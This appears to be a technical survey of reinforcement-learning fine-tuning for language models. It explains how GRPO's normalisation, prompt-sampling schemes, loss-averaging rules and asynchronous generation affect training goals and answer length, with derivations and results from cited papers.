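Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. In the limit of large groups, the division raises the share of the total update that comes from prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, starting from the same pass rates, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

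That simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own adjustable number and trained for 150 steps. Among the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average pass rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Some of this gap may come from larger steps, since the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. In a language model, improving results on one prompt can worsen them on another, but that couldn't happen in the simulation because the prompts shared no parameters.

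Dividing by the standard deviation also rescales anything else a developer puts into the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive the same arcsine goal and show that subtracting a drift penalty from the reward before normalisation changes that goal. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct but differ slightly in drift. Under plain GRPO, this group has no effect. With the penalty inside the reward, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation turns those slight differences into advantages of ordinary size. Yao and colleagues instead apply the penalty after computing the advantages.

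### Prioritising half-solved problems

A developer can also change the weights by drawing some prompts more often. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) applies prioritized replay to problems instead of stored transitions. A problem's priority is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on it, estimated from recent answers. This equals the average squared advantage in a group of answers when the program subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With eight answers, the priority is 0.25 if four are correct, about 0.19 if two or six are, and zero if all or none are.

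A problem with a priority of zero would never return to training, even if the policy later learned to solve it or forgot how. Fatemi's program therefore moves these problems into two pools, one for solved and one for unsolved, and retests a few from time to time. A problem returns to the main queue if the policy answers it correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

By default the program takes the problems at the top of the queue, but Fatemi also describes drawing them in proportion to priority. The effect of proportional drawing on the goal is easy to calculate. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, write a prompt's total weight as its sampling weight times its gradient weight, which is the effective weight again. Without standard-deviation scaling the gradient weight is 1, so the total is

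$$p(1-p)\times1=p(1-p).$$

With scaling, for large groups, it is

$$p(1-p)\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Both weights are highest at a pass rate of 50%. A prompt with a 10% pass rate gets 36% of the peak weight without scaling and 60% with it. Drawing prompts in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and then scaling would give every prompt a weight of 1, so the training goal would again be the average pass rate.

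These formulas treat the priorities as constants during each update, as the training program does. The goal is then the function whose slope is the weight. Without scaling, that function is $p^2/2-p^3/3$, which rises from $p=0$ to $p=1$, so a higher pass rate is always better. Multiplying priority by pass rate gives the wrong goal, $p^2(1-p)$, which falls once $p$ exceeds two-thirds. Maximising it would make the policy worse at problems it mostly solves.

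Taking only the top of the queue is stricter than proportional drawing, because every problem further down has zero weight until it reaches the top. Fatemi tested this rule by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 mathematics problems for 250 steps, with four problems per step, eight answers per problem and no standard-deviation scaling. One batch in eight was a random draw from the queue. The comparison run drew problems evenly and used each one once.

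The prioritized run was ahead at almost every evaluation on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, both for single attempts and for four attempts, but it left more than 600 of the 1,000 problems untried. Every problem started with a priority of 0.2, so problems that the policy had answered correctly three to five times out of eight ranked above those it had not tried. The result therefore compares repeated practice on fewer than 400 problems with a single pass over all 1,000. When training continued briefly past step 250, accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. Fatemi presents the experiment, which had no repeated runs, as a proof of concept and suggests limited exposure to new problems and too high a learning rate as possible causes of the plateau.

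Noisy judgements can distort the priorities this rule assigns, as they can with replay by surprise. If a judge scored answers to a prompt by tossing a coin, the prompt would keep a pass rate near 50% and the highest priority however long the policy trained on it. Human preference data contains prompts roughly like this.

Fatemi proposes a small change meant to shorten answers. A problem with six correct answers out of eight has the same priority as one with two, so the program adds a tiny bonus to a problem's priority when at least half its answers are correct. Fatemi argues that the loss tends to shorten responses when the model trains on correct answers and lengthen them when it trains on wrong ones. The experiment can't show whether the bonus works, because the only prioritized run used it, set to 0.0001, and there was no matching run without it.

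Outdated pass rates can bias selection toward easy prompts far more than such a bonus does. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy usually improves between visits to a prompt, so a recorded pass rate tends to be too low. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.01 per update, a prompt last seen at 50% will be at about 66% after 66 updates. Two samplers that estimated pass rates from past results drifted toward prompts that the policy actually solved 75% to 80% of the time.

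### Dropping groups with identical rewards

Bay and Yearick calculate from the Big-Math pass rates that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong, and so give GRPO no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and several universities, replaces these groups through dynamic sampling, which generates answers to more prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. This is meant to keep the number of useful prompts per batch constant, since gradients become noisier when fewer prompts contribute to them.

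Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the recipe's five additions. It was added last, so its contribution might have been different in another order. In tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, dynamic sampling generated 2.4 to 2.9 times as many rollouts as GRPO for the same number of updates. Outside mathematics, *MR-IQA-2* (2026) tested it on a model that rates image quality, where 16% of groups had identical rewards. Dynamic sampling needed 1.87 times as many rollouts there and improved two measures of correlation by 0.006 and 0.008. The researchers went back to GRPO because the extra training took too long.

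Dropping these groups doesn't by itself change the goal. They would have added zero to the update, and Okonkwo and colleagues prove that replacing them with groups from other randomly drawn prompts increases the average update's size without changing its direction. However, two other papers from 2026 describe a bias in the groups that remain. The table gives an example for a prompt with a 10% pass rate and groups of eight, using advantages without standard-deviation scaling.

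| Answer | Advantage from the true pass rate | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.90 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the last column with the first. On a hard prompt with a 10% success rate, groups with at least one success average about 18%. Measured against that higher baseline, correct answers get too little credit and wrong answers get too large a penalty. On easy prompts the error is reversed, so wrong answers get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, because the standard deviation is computed from the same selected group.

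Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, compare the last two columns. Dropping groups multiplies the average advantage of wrong answers on this prompt by 1.92 but barely changes it for correct answers. They conclude that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of making good use of rare correct ones.

Both calculations are right, but neither shows that dropping groups shifts the update. The factor of 1.92 arises because only the middle column includes zeros from the all-wrong groups. Each wrong answer in a mixed group has the same advantage as it would without filtering, and the upward and downward pushes within each group still balance before accounting for differences in length. Yang and colleagues note that the baseline is unbiased before selection. Without standard-deviation scaling, the average update per prompt drawn is $\tfrac{G-1}{G}\nabla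 p$ at every difficulty, whether or not the program keeps the groups with zero advantages.

The remedies do change the goal. Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half of a group is correct. In large groups this makes the prompt weight

$$\frac{2(1-p)+p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{2-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

for any prompt with a pass rate below 50%. At a pass rate of 10% the weight rises from 3.3 to 6.3, while prompts above 50% keep their old weights. On seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher than with the best competing method, for Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, taking each method's best checkpoint. Yang and colleagues also report gains from a method that gives hard prompts more weight. These results are better evidence that favouring hard prompts helps on mathematics than that dynamic sampling needed correcting.

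The goal would change, though, if the program replaced a silent group by generating new groups for the same prompt until one was mixed. With groups of eight, a prompt the model solves 10% of the time gives a mixed group 57% of the time, so its GRPO weight would rise from 2.3 to 4.1, while the weight of a prompt it solves 50% of the time would stay at about 1.9. Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO appears to resample this way, which may be partly why it improved the hardest prompts faster than GRPO did.

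Xiong and colleagues object to filtering for a different reason. A policy can't learn from hard prompts if the program keeps discarding their groups, and many of those prompts are solvable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of problems on one attempt but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. When all of a hard prompt's answers are wrong, its gradient is zero, so multiplying it doesn't help. Their method instead makes more attempts at hard prompts. One version makes the number of attempts proportional to $1/\sqrt p$ and multiplies each advantage by another $1/\sqrt p$. The total weight is $1/p$, an explicit choice of the weight for $h(p)=\log p$.

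### Designing a sampler from a goal

Okonkwo and colleagues turn the calculation around and start from the goal. If a developer wants to maximise the average of $F(p)$, the total prompt weight should be $F'(p)$. GRPO already supplies $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the sampler should draw prompts in proportion to

$$F'(p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

If the goal is to solve each problem at least once in $k$ attempts, the chance of success on a prompt with pass rate $p$ is $F(p)=1-(1-p)^k$, with slope $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The ideal sampler then draws prompts with a pass rate of $1/(2k)$ most often, which is 50% for $k=1$ and 12.5% for $k=4$. With $k=4$, it should draw a prompt with a 10% pass rate 3.5 times as often as one with a 50% pass rate.

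The researchers measure difficulty by $\psi=\arcsin\sqrt p$ because GRPO's goal is $2\psi$, so equal gains in $\psi$ count equally. On this scale, the ideal sampling curves are close to Gaussian, and $k$ sets both their centre, $\arcsin\sqrt{1/(2k)}$, and their width, $1/(2\sqrt k)$. Their program, ARCUS, estimates each prompt's position on the scale, allows for improvement since the prompt was last sampled, and lowers the score of prompts likely to give identical rewards. During training, it also moves the centre toward harder prompts as far as it can without wasting too many rollouts.

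They tested fixed centres as well, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Goal or method | Favoured pass rate | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 4 attempts correct | 87.5% | 44.6% | 64.9% |
| One attempt correct | 50% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| At least 1 of 2 correct | 25% | 46.3% | 69.3% |
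| At least 1 of 4 correct | 12.5% | 45.6% | 69.8% |
| At least 1 of 8 correct | 6.3% | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| ARCUS, moving centre | varies | 46.9% | 69.6% |
| GRPO, even sampling | none | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | none | 45.7% | 67.4% |

Favouring harder prompts mostly raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, but beyond a point it lowered single-attempt accuracy. The loss and the number of updates were the same throughout, so the sampler caused the differences, partly by changing how many groups were useful. With the centre at 6.3%, fewer than half the groups had mixed rewards, which probably explains why both scores fell. The moving centre did well on both measures, and ARCUS generated about half as many rollouts as dynamic sampling.

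### Does the choice matter in the end?

Davis and Recht see no general reason to maximise the average of some other increasing function $h$ of the pass rate instead of the plain pass rate. As with sample weights, the choice makes no difference to the goal if one policy can solve every prompt and training finds it, because pass rates of 1 maximise the average of any increasing $h$. They allow that the choice may affect how training gets there. They compare the debate over GRPO and simpler methods to the one over which loss to use for a classifier, where the usual options give comparable results with enough data.

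Real training doesn't reach that point. In Fatemi's run, no problem had reached the solved pool after 250 steps. Bay and Yearick note that in the DAPO run, the share of prompts with only correct answers rose over time but levelled off below 100%. On Big-Math, Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems, and reweighting can't create a correct answer for the policy to learn from. The weights matter before training reaches the optimum, even when prompts don't compete. In the simulation with separate parameters for each prompt, GRPO and Dr. GRPO share an optimum, but after 150 steps they were still 11 points apart on the hardest prompts.

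The choice of prompts can also affect how the policy writes. Okonkwo and colleagues found that training on harder prompts made responses longer. Their sampler also left the policy with higher entropy than GRPO did (0.27 versus 0.17), so its outputs stayed more varied. The sampler's scores depend only on pass rates, and both runs used the same reward, which had no term for length or variety.

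## How does averaging the loss over tokens make answers longer or shorter?

A reward applies to a whole answer, but training adjusts the probability of each token. The rule for combining the per-token losses, called the loss aggregation rule, therefore determines how much influence a long answer has compared with a short one. Some common rules favour certain lengths even among answers with the same reward. The reasoning below holds for any kind of reward, but nearly all the experiments used mathematics or other automatically checked tasks.

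### Where the length preference comes from

The policy gradient multiplies the advantage by $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the sum of the log-probability gradients for the answer's tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the full derivation, which never divides by the answer's length.

Suppose a program nevertheless divides each answer's gradient by some number $c(y)$. The average update is then

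$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{A(y)}{c(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{A(y)}{c(y)}\right],$$

with $A(y)$ and $c(y)$ held fixed for each answer. Training therefore acts as if the answer's score were $A/c$. If $c$ is the same for every answer, only the step size changes. If $c$ is the answer's own length, training favours different answers.

GRPO averages the loss within each answer and then across answers, so $c$ is the answer's length. *DAPO* averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so $c$ is the group's average length. Liu and colleagues set $c$ to a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, in Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), the variant without standard-deviation scaling.

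The table gives the weight on each token in an example group of two correct and two wrong answers. Each pair has one answer of 200 tokens and one of 2,000. The correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The weights leave out the factor of 1/4 that all three rules share.

| Answer | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens | Constant divisor of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
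| Correct, 200 tokens | +0.005 | +0.0009 | +0.0003 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.0005 | +0.0009 | +0.0003 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.005 | −0.0009 | −0.0003 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.0009 | −0.0003 |

Under GRPO's rule, a token in the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short one, so training favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the short one is reinforced ten times as strongly per token, so training favours brevity. The other two rules give equal weight to all tokens with the same advantage.

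Verma (2026) recommends the opposite remedy in the practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why*. The guide attributes length bias to averaging over all tokens and advises developers to average within each answer first. Verma argues that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly across many tokens, but this happens under the rule the guide recommends. Verma also credits Dr. GRPO with removing this bias, although Dr. GRPO does so by abandoning the within-answer average. The derivation shows that Liu and colleagues are right. A developer who followed Verma's advice because wrong answers were getting longer would weaken the penalty on the longest ones.

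Averaging over all tokens isn't quite neutral either. Each answer contributes to the group's average length, so a long wrong answer slightly reduces the penalty on itself and on the rest of its group. This effect shrinks as groups get larger. If the program computes the average separately for each group, prompts with long answers also get less weight.

### Why the average length can move either way

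Dividing the loss by answer length makes correct answers shorter and wrong ones longer, but a policy often can't predict whether an attempt will succeed. In that case, the effect on average length depends on how accuracy varies with length.

Suppose a policy writes answers of either 200 or 2,000 tokens, and the advantage is the reward minus the average reward. The last two columns show the average score $A/c$ of short answers minus that of long ones. If the difference is positive, training makes answers shorter.

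| Share of long answers | Accuracy of short answers | Accuracy of long answers | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | +0.00055 | +0.00018 |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | −0.00055 | −0.00018 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 40% | +0.00019 | +0.00053 |

In the first two rows, GRPO's rule gives short answers so much weight that it triples the push toward whichever length is more often correct. In the third row, the two effects cancel. In the last row, long answers are rare and usually wrong, and GRPO's rule pushes against them only about a third as hard.

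The last row resembles a problem that *DAPO* describes. Very long answers often contained gibberish or repeated words, and averaging the loss within each answer penalised these patterns too weakly, so length and entropy rose in an unhealthy way. Averaging over all tokens made length grow more steadily, but raised the AIME 2024 score by only one point, from 41% to 42%.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a case more like the first row. Its vision model lists the objects in crowded images, so a longer answer usually contains more objects. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages. The paper argues that averaging the loss within each answer would push the model to list fewer objects, so it uses a constant divisor instead. In a task like this, length bias can change what a model reports as well as how wordy it is.

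### Tests of Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Reward and answer length at first rose together under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Once the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length. Across five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy, and its wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. The answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training on mathematical text also grew longer under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

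These results suggest that the loss may have caused some of the steady growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. That casts doubt on the common interpretation that the answers grew longer because the model was learning to reflect.

Dr. GRPO also removes the standard deviation, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the length divisor. Still, the lengths of correct and wrong answers changed as the derivation predicts. Replaying rollouts by advantage had the opposite effect in experiments by Yoo and colleagues, making correct answers longer and wrong ones shorter.

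Other evidence for the asymmetry is weaker. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Between an early GRPO checkpoint and a later one, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. With so few problems, that difference could easily be due to chance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that repeated fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect answers led to longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct answers alone.

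The length bias doesn't explain every difference in accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only positive examples with training on only negative ones. The performance trends were the same when the researchers repeated the comparison using Liu and colleagues' rule.

The bias also predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm GRPO takes its clipping from. All five divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

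### Does averaging over all tokens introduce another bias?

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that averaging over all tokens has a flaw of its own, which they call sign-length coupling. If wrong answers are longer than correct ones, they contain more tokens, and so negative advantages receive more total weight than positive ones. *EviRover* (2026), a paper on a vision agent that uses search and image tools, makes the strongest case for this view. GRPO's advantages add up to zero across a group of $N$ answers. Once each advantage is multiplied by its answer's length $L_i$, the total becomes

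$$\sum_i L_iA_i=N\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,A),$$

which is negative whenever longer answers tend to have lower advantages.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show a departure from the policy gradient. Let $\bar g_i$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the tokens of answer $i$. The policy-gradient estimate for the group is proportional to $\sum_i A_iL_i\bar g_i$, which already contains the same products $A_iL_i$. According to *EviRover*, there is no reason for an answer to have more influence merely because it has more tokens. But a longer answer has more influence because each token was a separate choice, and changing the answer's probability means changing the probabilities of those choices.

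The extra negative weight doesn't push the policy in any direction by itself, because at any point in an answer, the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the tokens the policy might choose next is zero. The average update depends only on differences between what good and bad answers contain.

Huang and colleagues support their argument with training curves. Under averaging over all tokens, the reported loss stayed well above zero, while under the other rules it stayed close to zero. But before the policy has moved, each token's contribution to the loss is simply minus its advantage, so the reported loss is

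$$-\frac{\sum_iL_iA_i}{\sum_iL_i}.$$

This number is positive whenever wrong answers are longer, even if the gradient is exactly right, so the curves show that there was a length gap but don't establish that the updates were biased.

### What balanced aggregation changes

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose averaging the loss separately over all tokens in the correct answers and all tokens in the wrong ones, then weighting each average by the number of answers in its set. If correct answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 1,500, each token in a correct answer has three times the weight of a token in a wrong answer with an equally large advantage.

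In large groups, this doesn't introduce a new length bias. As in the derivation of GRPO's difficulty weights, if every correct answer's gradient has weight $b$ and every wrong answer's has weight $a$, the average update is $(b-a)\nabla p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Balanced aggregation, averaging over all tokens, and a constant divisor all have this form, so their average updates for any one prompt point in the same direction. They differ in how much each prompt counts and in how noisy the updates are.

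Balanced aggregation is in fact equivalent to a change of baseline. Suppose half of the answers in the example are correct, so that the average reward is 0.5 and the unscaled advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Now weight the average reward by length instead:

$$b_L=\frac{\sum_iL_ir_i}{\sum_iL_i}=\frac{500}{500+1500}=0.25.$$

The advantages become +0.75 for correct answers and −0.25 for wrong ones, the same 3:1 ratio that balanced aggregation produces. This removes the sign-length coupling, because 0.75 × 500 equals 0.25 × 1,500. The average update is unchanged, because the gap between correct and wrong answers is still 1, so the coupling does not bias the update. It does add noise, and this baseline minimises noise if the squared size of an answer's gradient is proportional to its length.

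The equivalence weakens in small groups. If only one answer is correct, the average over correct tokens is that answer's own average, as in GRPO, so balanced aggregation still favours short solutions to problems the policy rarely solves.

Huang and colleagues compared the three rules in groups of 16, using two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

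| Model and training set | Within each answer | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Balanced aggregation finished first in three of the four settings, sometimes by less than a point. Averaging over all tokens lost the most accuracy between peak and finish in every setting. This pattern fits an explanation based on noise. The researchers found that averaging within each answer did relatively well on the Qwen3 model. That model's wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones, but its answer lengths varied less overall.

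### The trade between bias and noise

Dividing by length may remain in use because it makes training steadier. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients of 128 answers to one mathematics question and found that the squared distance from the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to answer length. If that holds generally, GRPO's rule has the least noise relative to the size of its updates, and the other two rules are equally noisy by that measure. Shen and colleagues likewise describe Dr. GRPO as a trade-off, with less bias but noisier gradients.

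*EviRover* instead treats the lengths as sample weights and measures how much they reduce the effective sample size, which is $N/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of length divided by its mean. In the group with two answers of 200 tokens and two of 2,000, it is about 2.4 out of 4. This calculation assumes that $\bar g_i$ is equally noisy for every answer. *VL Norm* found that it is less noisy for long answers, so the formula overstates the reduction.

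He and colleagues tested the rules on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to make a target number. All the methods in this table calculated advantages with the same formula, which includes division by the standard deviation. The figures are each method's average accuracy at its best checkpoint.

| Rule | CountDown, 3B model | CountDown, 7B model | Mathematics, 3B model | Mathematics, 7B model |
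|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer | 81.1% | 82.7% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| Over all tokens | 80.0% | 80.4% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| Constant divisor | 78.1% | 79.0% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| VL Norm | 84.7% | 82.1% | 50.6% | 59.0% |

On CountDown, where answers often ran past the length limit, GRPO's rule beat the constant divisor by three to four points. The other two standard rules tended to produce entropy spikes, often followed by sudden drops in accuracy. On mathematics, the three standard rules scored within a point of one another.

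VL Norm divides each answer's gradient by its length, then rescales the weights so they add up to the same total in every group. He et al. call the result unbiased, but their proof treats an answer's length as a fixed number. Length depends on the policy, so it can't be moved outside the average. Within a group, the weights in the table's last row are exactly proportional to GRPO's, so they favor short correct answers and long wrong ones in the same way. The gains over GRPO must come from the rescaling, which keeps prompts with long answers from losing influence and updates from shrinking as answers grow.

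### Why GSPO shortens answers

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces GSPO, which replaces GRPO's per-token ratios with a single ratio for the whole answer. GSPO's gradient still contains a factor of $1/|y_i|$, so it has the same length preferences as GRPO. Yet answers become steadily shorter in some GSPO runs, which *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attributes to clipping.

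When GSPO clips an answer, it removes all of the answer's tokens from the update. The clipping limits usually differ for wrong and correct answers. In the experiments by Liu, Yin and colleagues, a wrong answer stopped contributing once its ratio fell by 0.2%, and a correct one once its ratio rose by 0.25%. They report that clipping therefore removes more wrong answers than correct ones.

In the example where short and long answers are equally accurate, the push toward short correct answers cancels the push away from short wrong ones as long as all answers are present. If clipping removes the wrong answers, only the correct ones remain, and short answers gain ten times as much as long ones. The policy then learns to write shorter answers even though they are no more accurate.

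LUSPO corrects this by multiplying each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. Clipping still removes more wrong answers than correct ones, but the remaining correct answers no longer gain more for being short. On validation problems, answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO. The model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 41.3% with LUSPO and 37.3% with GSPO. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answers averaged 11,014 tokens with LUSPO and 6,757 with GSPO, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was 76.3% and 59.2%, respectively.

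The training data also affects answer length. With GSPO, a vision-language model's answers became much shorter when the researchers trained it only on a set of image-based questions, but longer when they added harder mathematics problems. LUSPO scored higher than GSPO in both cases, by 2.0 and 2.3 points on average, so its advantage doesn't depend on GSPO's answers getting shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues say longer answers give the model more room to explore, but their experiments can't separate that effect from the benefit of a more accurate gradient.

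### PPO and problems the model can't solve

Fatemi justified a small bonus for easier problems with the idea that training on failures lengthens answers. The same idea appears in earlier work on PPO. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and every answer received a reward of −0.5. Answers grew longer as the loss fell.

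PPO uses a critic to estimate a separate advantage for each token. The final reward affects earlier tokens less and less, by a factor of $\lambda$ per token. With the common setting $\lambda=0.95$, these factors add up to $1/(1-\lambda)=20$ for any long answer. Averaging over $T$ tokens therefore gives a loss of about

$$-\frac{20R}{T},$$

where $R$ is the reward minus the critic's prediction just before the end. If $R=-0.5$, the loss is 0.05 for a 200-token answer and 0.005 for a 2,000-token one. If $R$ is positive, short answers have the lower loss.

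The policy learns to write more because about half of the penalty falls on the last 14 tokens, including the one that ends the answer. Training makes the policy less likely to stop there, and dividing by $T$ makes this effect stronger for short answers than for long ones. A lower loss for long answers isn't enough to cause this by itself, because the program takes the gradient on answers whose lengths are already fixed.

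The same distinction between the loss's value and its gradient answers an objection that Fatemi and colleagues raise against Liu and colleagues. They object that a longer answer increases both the sum of the token losses and the number of tokens that divides it. This is true of the loss's value, since the average loss of a GRPO answer is $-A$ at any length before the policy has moved. But the gradient is $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ times $A/|y|$, which still contains the length. Fatemi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in a different way, by showing that the first token of a short correct answer is generally reinforced more strongly than the first token of a long one.

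Every answer in the PPO experiment earned the same reward, so the exact policy gradient was zero and better results couldn't have caused the growth in length. The theorem also requires that the critic hasn't fully learned to predict failure, because $R$ becomes zero once the critic predicts −0.5. GRPO avoids this particular problem because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group earns the same reward. For PPO, Fatemi and colleagues recommend a second phase of training on problems the model can solve at least occasionally, so that positive rewards make its answers more concise.

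### When longer answers help

Correct answers are often shorter than wrong ones. Fatemi and colleagues report that one small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens on the MATH-500 problems it got right and 11,519 on those it got wrong. Hard problems take longer and produce more failures, so this difference doesn't show that being brief makes a model more accurate.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* gives better evidence because it trains the same models to write at different lengths, using several methods that include explicit penalties in the reward. On many of the mathematics and coding benchmarks, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. When trained with a length penalty that was stronger on problems it often solved, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers of about 6,600 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 24.7%. With no penalty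 and the loss averaged over all tokens, it wrote answers of more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. For a smaller Qwen3 model, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better.

Removing the bias from the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that answers will be the best length. An exact gradient wouldn't push the model toward longer answers that earned less reward, so the decline in accuracy must have other causes, such as noisy updates, too little training, or differences between training and test problems.

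The researchers also recorded which final answer each model gave most often to a problem. That answer kept getting more accurate as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single attempts had stopped improving, though individual attempts varied more widely around it. Longer reasoning can therefore make a majority vote over many attempts more accurate while leaving a single attempt no more accurate, or even less so.

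## What does asynchronous generation do to the length and age of training data?

In the training loop described so far, an update can't begin until every rollout in the batch has finished. A language model writes one token at a time, so extra hardware does little to speed up a single long answer. A few long answers can therefore delay the whole batch. To avoid this wait, many developers run generation and training in parallel, which they call asynchronous training. This saves a lot of time, but an answer's length now affects when it reaches training and how old it is by then.

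Answer lengths vary widely. *ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one step of a production training run, they ranged from 104 tokens to the limit of 100,000, which 1.3% of answers reached. The median was 13,400 tokens, but the longest tenth of answers each exceeded 69,400 and together contained 34% of all the tokens. On mathematics problems, *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest answer could be 28 times the median. At one step, the mean length was 3,536 tokens and the longest answer had 30,720. If each answer occupies one hardware slot and no new work arrives, the average slot is idle for (30,720 − 3,536)/30,720, or 88%, of the generation time.

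Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, timed training steps on six GPUs. A step took 97 seconds when generation and training alternated and 26 seconds when they overlapped.

### Short answers arrive first

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes how short answers dominate the first training batches in asynchronous generation because they finish first. Whether this bias lasts depends on what happens to the slow answers.

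Suppose the policy generates each answer at 50 tokens a second, and the program updates the policy every 120 seconds. Between updates, the program starts 100 answers, 80 with 1,000 tokens and 20 with 30,000. A short answer takes 20 seconds and usually finishes before the next update. A long one takes ten minutes and spans five updates.

| Interval between updates | Started (short, long) | Finished (short, long) | Long answers in progress at the end |
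|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 20 | 80, 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 80, 20 | 80, 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 80, 20 | 80, 0 | 100 |
| 6 and later | 80, 20 | 80, 20 | 100 |

For the first five intervals the policy trains only on short answers. From the sixth, the finished answers have the same mix as the started ones. The same holds for any mix of lengths. For answers of length class $k$, after $n$ intervals,

$$\text{finished}_k(n)=\text{started}_k(n)-\text{in progress}_k(n).$$

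The system can hold only a limited number of answers in progress, so the shortfall in long answers stops growing. In the example, it stays at 100. Long answers make up 4% of all answers finished so far after six intervals and 18% after fifty, and the share keeps approaching the true 20%. The bias is therefore a start-up effect, as long as the program eventually trains on every answer it starts. It can still have a lasting effect, because the early batches shape the policy that generates later answers.

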